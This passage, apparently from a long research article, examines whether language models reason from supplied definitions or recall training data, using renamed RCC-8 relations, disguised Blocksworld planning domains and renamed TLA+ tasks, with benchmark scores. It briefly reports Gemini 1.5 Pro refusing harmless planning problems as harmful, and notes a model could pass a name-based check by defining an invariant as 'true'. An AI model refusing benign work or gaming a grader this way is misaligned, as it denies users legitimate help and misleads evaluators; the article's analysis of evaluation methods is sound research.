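| PO | x and y do not touch | DC |
| EC | x and y coincide | EQ |
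| EQ | x and y touch but share no interior | EC |
| TPP | y is inside x and does not touch x's boundary | NTPPi |
| NTPPi | x is inside y and touches y's boundary | TPP |
| NTPP | y is inside x and touches x's boundary | TPPi |
| TPPi | x is inside y and does not touch y's boundary | NTPP |

In the question about the park, the town and the country, the premises are EC(park, town) and NTPP(town, country), and the published answer is PO, TPP or NTPP. Under the new definitions, the park and the town coincide, and the country lies inside the town, touching its boundary. The country must then also lie inside the park, touching its boundary, so the only right answer is NTPP, and a model that recalled the published answer would be wrong.

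To find the recall-only score, we can count the questions, out of 80, on which the published answer is still right.

The swap doesn't change the answers to any of the eight converse questions. DC, EC, PO and EQ are each their own converse, and the swap exchanges their names only with one another. TPP and TPPi are converses of each other, and so are NTPPi and NTPP, whose meanings they are given. A model can therefore answer every converse question correctly from memory while ignoring the swapped definitions.

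The swap changes the size of the correct set for all eight neighbourhood questions, because each relation exchanges names with one that has a different number of neighbours. DC (one neighbour) swaps with PO (four), EC (two) with EQ (five), and TPP and TPPi (three each) with NTPP and NTPPi (two each).

Only two of the 64 compositions, DC with itself and PO with itself, keep their answers. Both allow all eight relations, and swapping names within the full set leaves it unchanged. Checking the other 62 against the published table turns up no further match.

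That makes ten questions out of 80, a recall-only score of 12.5%. A less careful choice of swap could have made the test much weaker. Suppose Cohn and Blackwell had exchanged TPP with TPPi and NTPP with NTPPi and left the other names alone, which may seem the most natural choice:

| Questions | Total | Same answer under the QSTRBench swap | Same answer if only inverses trade names |
|---|---|---|---|
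| Converses | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Neighbourhoods | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Compositions | 64 | 2 | 26 |
| All | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 42 (52.5%) |

A model that ignored all of the new definitions could still score 52% under that second swap, so an evaluator might mistakenly think it had followed half of them.

The swap in QSTRBench could also be stronger. Swapping the names of the four relations that are their own converses with those of the other four would change the answers to all eight converse questions. For example, "DC" might then mean TPP, whose converse is TPPi, so the remembered answer "DC" would be wrong.

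Exact-match scoring matters here too, because recalled answers can earn partial credit on the Jaccard index. For ten of the 64 compositions, the remembered answer differs from the right one only by having EC in place of EQ. For DC followed by PO, for example, the published answer is DC, EC, PO, TPP or NTPP, and the right answer under the swap is DC, EQ, PO, TPP or NTPP. The published answer would score two thirds on the Jaccard index. Over all 64 compositions, pure recall would average about 0.32 on the Jaccard index but only 0.03 on exact match.

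### o1's answers under the swap

o1 scored 0.80 with the swapped names, or about 64 of the 80 questions. Recall by name can explain at most ten of those. Even if o1 got all ten right, it also answered about 54 of the other 70 correctly, or 77%, and for those it had to use the new definitions. The familiar names did not stop it from following the prompt.

As with nonce names, o1 could still have recognised RCC-8 in the definitions, translated the names back and relied on memory. For example, the swapped prompt defines PO as holding between regions that are disconnected, which is the usual meaning of DC. Cohn and Blackwell mention this possibility, suggesting that o1 either reasoned explicitly or used similarities between the prompt's definitions and those in the literature.

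Gardelakos and colleagues, who also disguised the names in both of their calculi, found some evidence that models recognise RCC-8. With the new names, o3's Jaccard score on RCC-8 barely moved, from 99.57% to 99.41%, but its score on compass directions fell from 99.66% to 62.56%. The researchers take the stable RCC-8 scores as a sign that models such as o3 had seen this calculus in training. The two results would fit a model that recognises RCC-8 under new names but not the compass calculus. The new names may also have made the compass questions harder because "NE" visibly combines "N" and "E", and an arbitrary label loses that connection.

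The swapped prompt, like the nonce prompts, leaves out the name of the calculus. A prompt that named RCC-8 but defined DC as partial overlap would contradict the literature, and a model might reasonably treat the definition as a mistake. But leaving out the name also makes the prompt less likely to trigger recall, so the test is milder than it would be if only the definitions had been swapped. A version with the usual names and definitions but no mention of RCC-8 would separate the effect of omitting the name from the effect of swapping the definitions.

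Cohn's 2023 test of ChatGPT-4 combined the same two changes. Cohn put an X before every name, so that DC became XDC, and removed the sentence that identified RCC-8. ChatGPT-4's judgements about which individual relations were possible fell from 71.94% correct to 67.09%. Cohn could not tell whether the disguise or random variation caused the drop. The counts behind the two percentages also imply different numbers of correct relations for the same 49 questions, 134 in one and 167 in the other, so the drop deserves little weight.

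Under the swap, o1 got about 16 questions wrong per run, and those errors could be more informative than the total score. If many of the wrong answers matched the published table, o1 would have reverted to the usual meanings. If they were scattered over other sets, faulty reasoning would be a better explanation. Cohn and Blackwell have released every response, so anyone could count the matches.

o1 scored about 80% on both the deleted and swapped versions, so it could answer from memory when the prompt contained no definitions and could also follow definitions that conflicted with the usual names. These results don't show which it did on the ordinary questions, where both methods give the same answer.

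### Diagrams in place of definitions

A model can only recognise RCC-8 from the wording of its definitions if the prompt contains that wording. Cohn and Blackwell replaced it with small text diagrams, in which X marks space that only region x occupies, Y marks space that only y occupies, B marks space that both occupy, and a tilde marks empty space:

| Relation | Diagram |
|---|---|
| DC | `XXXX~YYYY` or `YYYY~XXXX` |
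| EC | `XXXXYYYY` |
| PO | `XXBBYY` |
| TPP | `BBYY` or `YYBB` |
| NTPP | `YBBY` |
| TPPi | `BBXX` or `XXBB` |
| NTPPi | `XBBX` |
| EQ | `BBBB` |

o1's accuracy fell to 0.53 with diagrams and nonce names. It showed no comparable drop on RCC-8 with the same diagrams and the usual names, and nonce names did not lower it much when the definitions were in words. Accuracy therefore dropped sharply only when o1 had neither the familiar names nor the familiar wording.

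Recall is a simple explanation for o1's lower score with nonce names. The prompt with diagrams and usual names also mentions RCC-8, so o1 could ignore the diagrams and answer from memory, as it did when there were no definitions. With nonce names, it had to use the diagrams. Cohn and Blackwell therefore treat the low score as some evidence that models rely on training data.

They also point out that o1 may be bad at reading such diagrams, and that the usual names would hide this weakness. In their combined results for several calculi, accuracy fell when diagrams replaced ordinary language. The two explanations can both be true, because a model that reads diagrams poorly will rely more on memory when the prompt contains only diagrams.

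The diagrams could mislead even a careful reader because they are one-dimensional, while the questions are about regions in general. If x, y and z are unbroken strips on a line, and x touches y and y touches z, then x and z can't merely touch each other. They are either on opposite sides of y, with a gap between them, or on the same side, where one contains the other. Regions on a map could also touch or partially overlap. However, only three of the 64 compositions have different answers for unbroken strips: EC with EC, EC with PO, and PO with EC. Getting those three wrong would lower a score on the 80 questions by less than four percentage points, much less than the drop.

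A more serious ambiguity concerns left and right. The prompt shows both arrangements for DC, TPP and TPPi, but only one for EC and PO, with x on the left. A model that took this literally would read EC as "x touches y from the left". It would then conclude that EC followed by EC always gives DC, although six relations are possible. The prompt also states that the eight relations cover every case, so a careful reader could infer that EC and PO include the mirror images. Asking o1 which nonce word applies to `YYBBXX` would show whether it had made that inference.

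Despite these obstacles, o1 answered about 42 of the 80 questions correctly, while guessing would get only one or two. This is probably the best evidence in the RCC-8 experiments that o1 can reason from supplied definitions, since it had no familiar names or wording to match. The score may underestimate that ability, because o1 might have done better with clearer diagrams. But o1 could still have recognized RCC-8 from the diagrams or from the introduction, which is the same as in the other nonce prompts.

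### Definitions as formulas

Two further versions define the relations in logic and keep the usual names. The formulas start from a single relation, C(x,y), which holds if x and y share at least one point. The rest follows in steps:

1. x is part of y, or P(x,y), if every region connected to x is also connected to y.
2. x and y overlap, or O(x,y), if some region is part of both.
3. x is a proper part of y, or PP(x,y), if x is part of y but y is not part of x.
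4. EC(x,y) holds if x and y are connected but do not overlap.
5. TPP(x,y) holds if x is a proper part of y and some region z is externally connected to both. NTPP(x,y) holds if x is a proper part of y and no such z exists.

A town on a country's border is a tangential proper part of the country, because a field just across the border can touch both. No region outside the country can touch a town in its interior.

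In one version, these formulas use ordinary logical symbols such as ∀ and ∃, and o1's accuracy changed little. In the other, they are in LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, and accuracy fell to 0.65. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that the code may obscure the concepts. They also think o1 saw few RCC-8 definitions in LaTeX, because the papers are public but, as far as they know, their LaTeX files are not.

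The LaTeX score is lower than the 0.81 that o1 achieved with no definitions. The prompt still mentioned RCC-8 and used its usual names, so o1 could have ignored the formulas and answered from memory. Evidently it did not do so consistently, and trying to use the formulas may have caused mistakes. This complicates the use of deletion as a baseline, because a model that misreads the definitions can do worse with them than it would from memory alone.

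## Planning problems with random names

RCC-8 has only 64 compositions, so a model could have learned the whole table in training. For planning, a program can generate new problems for each test, and the solutions to those problems can't be in text written before they existed. But models may still remember how the best-known planning puzzles work, so since 2023 researchers have changed the names in those puzzles to find out how much this memory affects the results.

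### Blocksworld under three sets of names

A classical planning problem describes the world as a list of facts. Actions change the facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to a goal. The kinds of facts and actions available make up the domain. Blocksworld is a domain with blocks on a table and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it from one.

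Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Here is the action of picking up a block x under three sets of names. The strings in the last column are only an illustration.

| | Usual names | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick-up x | attack x | xq3v x |
| Preconditions | clear x, on-table x, hand-empty | province x, planet x, harmony | m8tz x, p0ld x, w5ye |
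| Becomes true | holding x | pain x | j2rk x |
| Becomes false | clear x, on-table x, hand-empty | province x, planet x, harmony | m8tz x, p0ld x, w5ye |

Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to put blue on red. The hand can't pick up the blue block first, because red is on top of it. A correct plan is to unstack red from blue, put down red, pick up blue and stack blue on red. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same plan becomes "feast red blue, succumb red, attack blue, overcome blue red."

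A program can check plans for both versions the same way. It starts from the initial facts, confirms that each action's preconditions hold, applies the action's effects, and checks whether the goal is met at the end. Most of the studies below use a checker called VAL. Any plan that works counts as correct, so the evaluator needs no answer key. Guessing rarely succeeds, because one impossible step makes the whole plan fail.

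Drew McDermott, a planning researcher, introduced disguised domains to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked on any domain. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) disguises Blocksworld in two ways. One version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces its names with English words unrelated to blocks, and the other uses random strings of letters and digits.

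Misleading words and random strings both remove whatever help the usual names gave, but misleading words may also interfere, since "attack" suggests things that picking up a block does not involve. Unlike a swapped name, "attack" has no published meaning in Blocksworld, so a model that relies on its everyday sense won't make one predictable error. Random strings suggest nothing, but they are awkward to read and copy. Mystery Blocksworld's vocabulary has also been public since early 2023, so newer models may have seen it in training, which would make it a weaker disguise.

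### GPT-4 and o1

The first models tested did so poorly with the usual names that renaming could hardly lower their scores. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 solved none of 600 Mystery problems and that its successor, InstructGPT, solved seven. With the usual names, GPT-3 solved only six of the 600, even with a worked example in the prompt.

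Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems under the usual names, one under the misleading names and none under random strings. With an example, it solved 206, 26 and 12 respectively. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning "should be robust to name change".

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls the underlying process "approximate retrieval". On this view, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from the text it was trained on, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. Familiar names help the model find that text, so renaming should make retrieval less effective without affecting planning ability.

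One follow-up doesn't fit this account neatly. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) added to the Mystery prompt a translation of every new name back into ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 could then have translated the problem, solved it as usual and translated the plan back, which should have brought its score near its usual 35%, but it reached only 10%. The researchers interpreted this as a failure to combine steps of reasoning. Lost access to memory also can't explain the whole drop, since most of it remained after the translation restored that access.

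Misleading words can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery problems on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better. These are the shares of the 600 problems that GPT-4, o1-preview (the first public version of o1) and the smaller o1-mini solved. The o1-mini figure for random strings comes from *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a fuller study by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024).

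| Model | Usual names | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |

On Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52% when random strings replaced the usual names. Its average time per Blocksworld problem rose from 40 seconds with the usual names to 83 on Mystery and 111 with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as an "approximate reasoner", in contrast to earlier models, which they regarded as approximate retrievers.

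The last column of the table combines two changes. The researchers made the random-string version in case o1 had seen the Mystery vocabulary in training, but they also switched the prompt from English sentences to PDDL, the formal language that planning programs read. In the 2023 study, that switch alone cut GPT-4's score with the usual names from 210 to 106. Some of o1-preview's fall from 53% to 37% may therefore come from the change in format.

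The most direct evidence of recall comes from *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, in which Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky (2024) trained a language model to write plans and then tested it on Blocksworld with the Mystery vocabulary, which it had never seen. None of its plans could be carried out. The model tended to ignore the new names and answer with the original Blocksworld actions, as one would expect from recall. Because the prompt didn't contain those actions, the error also implies that the model recognized the problem as Blocksworld. The score of zero doesn't show whether any of the plans would have worked if their actions had been translated into the Mystery vocabulary.

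### Eight domains and 360 new tasks

By 2025, the best models could handle much larger problems. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid), Miconic (running an elevator) and Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies). They generated 45 new tasks per domain, 360 in all, some with hundreds of blocks or passengers. Each model got one attempt per task, without tools, and VAL checked every plan.

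The prompt gave the domain and the task in PDDL, with solved examples from two other domains. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects. The 2026 revision of the study added newer models.

| Model | Solved, usual names | Solved, random strings | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
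| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

LAMA, a conventional planning program, solved 204 tasks with each set of names. GPT-4.1, the only model in the table that doesn't write out long reasoning before answering, solved none of the tasks with random names.

The tasks were new, so the models are very unlikely to have recalled whole plans. Some of the valid plans had more than 500 steps, and each step had to be possible after all the earlier ones. But a model could recall the meaning of the actions and a general method. In Blocksworld, for instance, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up is enough. Corrêa and colleagues take the drops as a sign that the models still depend on the meanings of names, but note that the drops are smaller than those of earlier models.

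Totals can hide large movements within domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 155 to 146, which looks like near-immunity to renaming. But it gained 23 tasks in four domains and lost 32 in the other four:

| Domain | Usual names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 21 | 28 |
| Spanner | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | 22 | 27 |
| Rovers | 6 | 8 |
| Childsnack | 38 | 25 |
| Miconic | 23 | 9 |
| Sokoban | 9 | 5 |
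| Floortile | 6 | 5 |

With one attempt per task, it is hard to tell how much of this is chance. By contrast, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer tasks in all eight domains.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that it needed the extra reasoning to make up for the missing meanings. The number of tasks it solved stayed stable, so that measure doesn't reflect the difference.

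### Recognition in Gemini's reasoning

A planning domain can be recognisable even when every name in it is a random string. In Blocksworld, the renamed action for picking up a block still applies to one object, requires three facts and makes one new fact true, and another action still reverses it exactly. A model that has seen many descriptions of Blocksworld could identify the domain from this pattern.

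Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for some domains. In its written reasoning on the renamed tasks, it named four of the eight domains, and it never named the other four. If recognition protected the model from the effect of new names, it should have lost fewer tasks in the domains it named. Adding up the results by domain gives:

| Domains | Tasks | Solved, usual names | Solved, random strings | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
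| Named in the reasoning | 180 | 104 | 97 | 7 |
| Never named | 180 | 141 | 134 | 7 |

Each group had a net loss of seven tasks, or 7% of the solved tasks in the recognised domains and 5% in the others. These results show no sign that recognition helped.

However, the comparison is too crude to show that recognition doesn't help. The two groups contain different domains, and the recognised ones were harder for Gemini even with the usual names. Gemini might have lost many more tasks in those domains if it had not recognised them. The figures are also net losses from single attempts, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show that scores in one domain can move a long way in either direction. A stronger test would take the same task and compare attempts in which the model named the domain with attempts in which it did not.

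The more informative row covers the domains Gemini never named, where it kept 134 of its 141 solved tasks. It could evidently plan well from the supplied definitions without first identifying the domain in writing. It may still have recognised some of these domains, since written reasoning can omit things that influence an answer.

Recognising the problem also helps a model less in planning than in answering questions about RCC-8. A model that recognises RCC-8 can look up the answer in a remembered table. Recognising Blocksworld makes planning easier because the meanings are familiar, but the model still has to work out a plan for the particular arrangement of blocks. This seems to be what happened with QwQ-32B, which identified Blocksworld behind random strings and finished in far fewer tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not see it name the puzzle under any of their other vocabularies.

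### Holding the problems fixed

The studies by Valmeekam, Corrêa and their colleagues either keep all of a task's original names or replace all of them. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names gradually. They wanted to separate a problem's structural difficulty, measured by the length of its shortest plan, from the readability of its names. In 40 Blocksworld problems, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. Renaming does not change the length of the shortest plan, so any change in the score must come from the names or from chance.

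| Names replaced | Problems solved by Qwen 2.5-72B | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 16 of 40 | 40.0% | 26–55% |

The intervals are wide, and Debnath and colleagues rely only on the difference between the first row and the last. The model never refused or reported that no plan existed. All the additional failures were plans with malformed or impossible actions.

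With half of the names replaced, the model had already lost eight of its 27 solved problems. The remaining names should have been enough to identify the domain, since even "pick-up" or "on-table" points to Blocksworld. The loss therefore suggests that names also help at each step of a plan, although the evidence from 40 problems is weak.

Using the same problems throughout mattered because comparing different problem sets can hide the effect of renaming. In another part of the study, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 35% of a separately generated set with uninformative names. Those two figures alone would suggest that renaming does no harm.

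The experiment shows that readable names help Qwen, but it doesn't show why. Meaningless names could hurt its performance by preventing recall or by being harder to keep track of. Qwen also had at most 2,048 tokens for its whole answer, far fewer than QwQ-32B typically used on a Mystery problem it solved. That left Qwen little room for extra reasoning, if extra reasoning can make up for missing names.

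### Misleading, random and mismatched names

Whether misleading words or random strings do more harm seems to depend on the model. GPT-4 and o1-preview did worse with random strings, though o1-preview was also tested with a new format. The tests in *EvoPlan* show that some recent models do worse with misleading words.

Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, built a system in which a language model proposes a plan, a checker reports the first action that fails and its unmet precondition, and the model tries again. They tested it on four versions of Blocksworld. In the fourth, called Misalignment, the actions and facts have new names but the goal still uses the ordinary names. They took the success rates for GPT-4o without a checker and for Fast Downward, a conventional planner, from earlier work.

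| System | Usual names | Misleading words | Random strings | Mismatched goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 34% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| EvoPlan with Qwen3-32B | 99.7% | 74% | 78.7% | 100% |
| EvoPlan with gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 76.7% | 100% | 98% |
| EvoPlan with Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Random strings did not lower gpt-oss-120b's success rate, but misleading words made it fail almost a quarter of the problems. Qwen3-32B solved similar shares of the problems in both versions but used 3.7 times as many tokens on the misleading one. Nukapotula and colleagues say the misleading words lengthened its reasoning, and they had to raise its token budget for that version. The higher budget may explain some of the increase in tokens.

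A worked example shows how misleading names can lead to mistakes. The goal was to put a yellow block on a pink one and the pink one on an orange one. In its first attempt, the model wrote "attack pink" and then "attack orange", where "attack" meant "pick up". The checker reported that "harmony", the new name for "hand-empty", was not true, because the model had tried to pick up the orange block while still holding the pink one. The original name would have been a reminder that the hand was full. The final plan worked, but it included putting the yellow block down and immediately picking it up again, a wasted step that would be easier to notice with ordinary names.

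The choice of misleading words also affects scores. Across 15 sets of names for the same Blocksworld problems, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%, compared with 96% under the usual names. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they had little to do with each other. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found that names chosen to confuse a model hurt its planning far more than random ones, even when it showed some understanding of the renamed domain. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) likewise reports that random strings were the least harmful kind of renaming in games. A model's score on Mystery Blocksworld, which uses one particular vocabulary, could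 therefore have been very different with another.

### Retrieval or an aid to search

The prompt contains everything a planner needs, and planners such as LAMA and Fast Downward do equally well under any consistent set of names. The argument for the retrieval reading is that if a language model solves 210 problems with one set of names and almost none with another, it wasn't using the definitions.

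A planner like LAMA never uses the meanings of names, so renaming can't hurt its performance. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver et al. (2023) point out that names are unimportant to standard planners but very important to people trying to understand a domain, and they expected names to matter to language models too. "Stack" and "unstack" are obviously opposites, and a hand that is "holding" something is obviously not "empty". The renamed definitions imply the same relationships, but a solver has to work them out and keep track of them. Using good names to choose the next step is a legitimate way to search for a plan, and it doesn't require having seen the solution.

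This use of meaning can be an advantage when the wording of a problem is mismatched. In a set of household tasks, some goals required an object to be "heated" while the available actions made objects "hot". Fast Downward solved none of the 75 tasks with such a mismatch, because no action produced the required fact. EvoPlan used a language model to match the words and solved 98.5% of the full set of 134 tasks.

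The two readings also differ on what extra reasoning should do. If names are only an aid, a model should be able to make up for their loss by reasoning longer, which fits the longer reasoning of o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kharlapenko and colleagues found further evidence by measuring QwQ-32B's internal activity for each action as it reasoned about renamed problems. The patterns for the same action under different names grew more alike over roughly the first 7,000 tokens. When they inserted patterns from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new ones, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. Apparently, the model was learning what the new words meant in this puzzle, and some of its failures came from not having learned them well enough.

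The idea that models retrieve plans from memory fits the 2023 results for GPT-4 and the model trained by Huang and colleagues better than it fits recent reasoning models. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each under the usual names, and 39 (78%) found a valid plan. The study has no such figure for people given the names "attack", "planet" and "harmony". If people also did much worse with those names, a similar drop in a model, even GPT-4, would be weak evidence that it had been retrieving its plans from memory.

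## How much of a renaming drop is memory

The planning studies could not show how much of a drop comes from lost memory, because outsiders don't know exactly what the models saw in training. Studies of renamed code have the same problem, and researchers interpret similar results in different ways. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had language models predict the output of programs. Replacing the informative names lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. A program's output doesn't depend on its names, so they took the drop as a sign that models exploit memorised naming patterns. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, also found that scores generally fall as names become less informative, but concluded that models give names too much weight.

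Comparing the drops on old and new material can help show how much is due to memory. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, rewrote faulty Java code without changing what it did, replacing names with synonyms and changing the form of loops and conditions. On older bugs, which the models had probably seen in training, the success rates of seven models fell by 4 to 16 percentage points. On newer bugs, the three models tested showed no consistent fall. For four open models, the drop also tended to increase with familiarity within the most familiar code. These results suggest that memory plays some part. But the older and newer bugs are different problems, and the three models could repair only 15 to 37 of the newer ones. Renaming alone also rarely lowered success rates measurably, except for one model.

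In October 2026, Bisharat and colleagues used ALIAS to examine the renaming test on 111 tasks in TLA⁺. They found that a drop in score after renaming can combine the effects of no longer being able to rely on memory, the difficulty of working with unfamiliar names, and a grading rule that requires names that don't appear in the prompt.

### The Barrier task

A TLA⁺ specification lists a system's variables, the values they may start with, and the steps that may change them. One of the 111 tasks asks for a barrier, which makes several processes wait for one another. A module in Differdange (2025), *Specifying and Verifying Safety Properties of Parallel Programming Algorithms*, matches the task's description. Its main definitions amount to this:

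- Init: every process starts at b0, outside the barrier.
- Next: either one process moves from b0 to b1, or, if all of them are at b1, they all return to b0 together.
- Spec: the system starts as Init requires, and every later step either follows Next or changes nothing.

TLC, the model checker for TLA⁺, has four states to explore when there are two processes: both at b0, either one alone at b1, and both at b1. TLC can check an invariant, which must hold in every state, such as "each process is at b0 or b1". It can also check a property of sequences of states. For the barrier, if one process is at b0 and another is at b1, the one at b1 must still be there after the next step. A specification that let a process leave early would fail this check.

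A configuration file lists, by name, what TLC should check. For Barrier, it lists the invariant TypeOK and the property BarrierProperty. TLC looks for definitions with exactly those names in the model's module. The model receives only an English description, not the configuration file. The description mentions "a type correctness condition" and "a temporal barrier property" but doesn't include either name.

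Bisharat and colleagues renamed tasks by replacing each name chosen by the specification's author with a random string of the same length. TypeOK became Octvcq and BarrierProperty became Bvwcdylhaazalut. They kept the length because the layout of a TLA⁺ formula affects its meaning, so a longer name could change how the parser groups the conditions.

They changed the English description more cautiously. Names are often ordinary words, so blind replacement turned "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm". They therefore left lowercase words and module names unchanged. Words such as "barrier" and "process" and the names of published algorithms stayed in the prompt, so a model could still recognise a familiar system.

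### Names the prompt never states

The first experiment took its tasks and grading rule from *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026). An answer counts as correct if it parses and passes TLC with the task's configuration file. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote five specifications per task under each set of names.

Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 28.3% with the original names to 18.2% with the new ones, a drop of 10.1 points (95% interval 5.0 to 15.7). GPT-5's accuracy fell from 9.2% to 7.0%, and the interval for its drop includes zero. The usual reading attributes the drop to memory, which would then account for about a third of Opus 4.8's correct answers with the original names.

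But 78 of the 111 tasks require at least one name that the description doesn't state. Splitting the results for Opus 4.8 by this feature changes the picture:

| Tasks | Number | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required name is missing from the description | 78 | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| The description states every required name | 33 | 68.5% | 61.2% |
| All | 111 | 28.3% | 18.2% |

With the original names, a model can sometimes guess the names the configuration file requires. TypeOK is a conventional name for an invariant about types, and the phrase "a temporal barrier property" suggests BarrierProperty. After renaming, no model could guess Bvwcdylhaazalut, so an otherwise perfect specification of the barrier fails whether or not the model has seen the original.

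Weighted by group size, the 78 tasks with a missing name account for about 8 points of the 10-point drop. The other 33 tasks lost 7.3 points on average, but the interval, from −2.4 to 18.2, is too wide to show whether renaming lowered their scores.

The score of zero also doesn't distinguish recall from guessing. If Opus 4.8 remembered some of the missing names from the published files, that memory would have helped it before the renaming but not after. Guessing names from convention would produce the same pattern.

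Bisharat and colleagues tried two further ways of explaining the drop. In one, Opus 4.8 proposed meaningful new names to replace the originals, which should have restored some of the lost accuracy if the random strings had been the problem. On the 77 tasks for which this renaming worked, Opus 4.8 scored 30.1% with the original names, 19.7% with random names and 20.0% with meaningful ones. Because of the grading rule, these scores are almost no evidence about whether the readability of names matters. The configuration file still required names that the description didn't give, and a sensible hidden name is nearly as hard to guess as a random one.

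The other check tested for memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a published file, along with the file's location, and asking it to continue the file exactly. Opus 4.8 reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens for 46 of the 111 files. It did the same for 25 renamed copies, which exist nowhere online, because TLA⁺ files share a lot of standard text. After renaming, its score fell by 8.7 points on the 46 tasks whose files it could continue and by 11.1 points on the other 65. If memory had caused most of the drop, the score would probably have fallen more on the 46 tasks.

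### Grading by behaviour

Giving the model every required name would fix the grading, and in TLA+-Bench it raised the best model's score from 16% to 26%. But a list of names also shows the model which properties to write, and choosing them is part of the task.

For a fairer comparison, Bisharat and colleagues regraded the same outputs by what the specified systems do. The new grader looks for a way to match the variables and constants in the model's specification with those in the human-written one, the reference. It then uses TLC to check both directions:

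1. Everything the model's system can do, the reference system can also do, and it satisfies the reference's properties.
2. Every step the reference system can take, the model's system also allows.

A barrier at which no process ever moved would pass a check of the first direction alone, because it would never break a rule. But it would fail a check of the second direction, because the reference allows a process to go from b0 to b1.

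The grader handles 90 of the 111 tasks. It accepted all 90 renamed references and rejected all 105 deliberately altered ones, which had changes such as a different comparison or starting value. The altered versions were fairly easy to reject, since Bisharat and colleagues kept only those that TLC could already tell apart from the originals. The grader can still reject a correct answer if its structure is very different from the reference's, for example if it splits one of the reference's variables into two.

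These are the results on the same 90 tasks under both grades:

| Model and grade | Original names | New names | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, by name | 31.8% | 21.3% | 10.4 (4.7 to 16.9) |
| Opus 4.8, by behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 (−0.9 to 7.3) |
| GPT-5, by behaviour | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.0 (−3.6 to 3.3) |

GPT-5's score dropped 2.4 points on these tasks under the name-based grade. On Barrier, all five specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote after renaming failed when graded by name and passed when graded by behaviour. Across the 64 tasks with a missing name, Opus 4.8 fell from 12.5% to zero by name, but only from 22.8% to 20.3% by behaviour. Some of its working specifications failed the name-based grade, both before and after renaming, because of the names they used.

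The name-based grade also passes some incorrect outputs, because TLC uses the model's own definition of each property. A model could define TypeOK as "true" and pass that check. Of the outputs that passed only the name-based grade, some described systems that behaved differently from the reference, and others failed the behavioural grade only because of that grade's limitations. If all of these outputs are counted as correct, the drop for Opus 4.8 is 5.1 points, still half the original figure.

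Hidden names no longer mattered under the new grade, so meaningful names could be tested properly. On 61 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 37.7% with meaningful names and 39.0% with random ones. The interval for the difference is about ten points wide, too wide to show whether meaningful names help.

The remaining 3.1 points could come from memory, from the difficulty of the new names, or from chance. Recognition could also have kept the drop small, since the renamed descriptions still named algorithms such as Paxos. Bisharat and colleagues found no sign of this. Opus 4.8 lost 1.2 points on tasks that named a known algorithm and 4.1 on the others, but the difference is well within chance. The comparison is also rough, because the tasks with famous names were much harder for the model.

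### Training on half of the tasks

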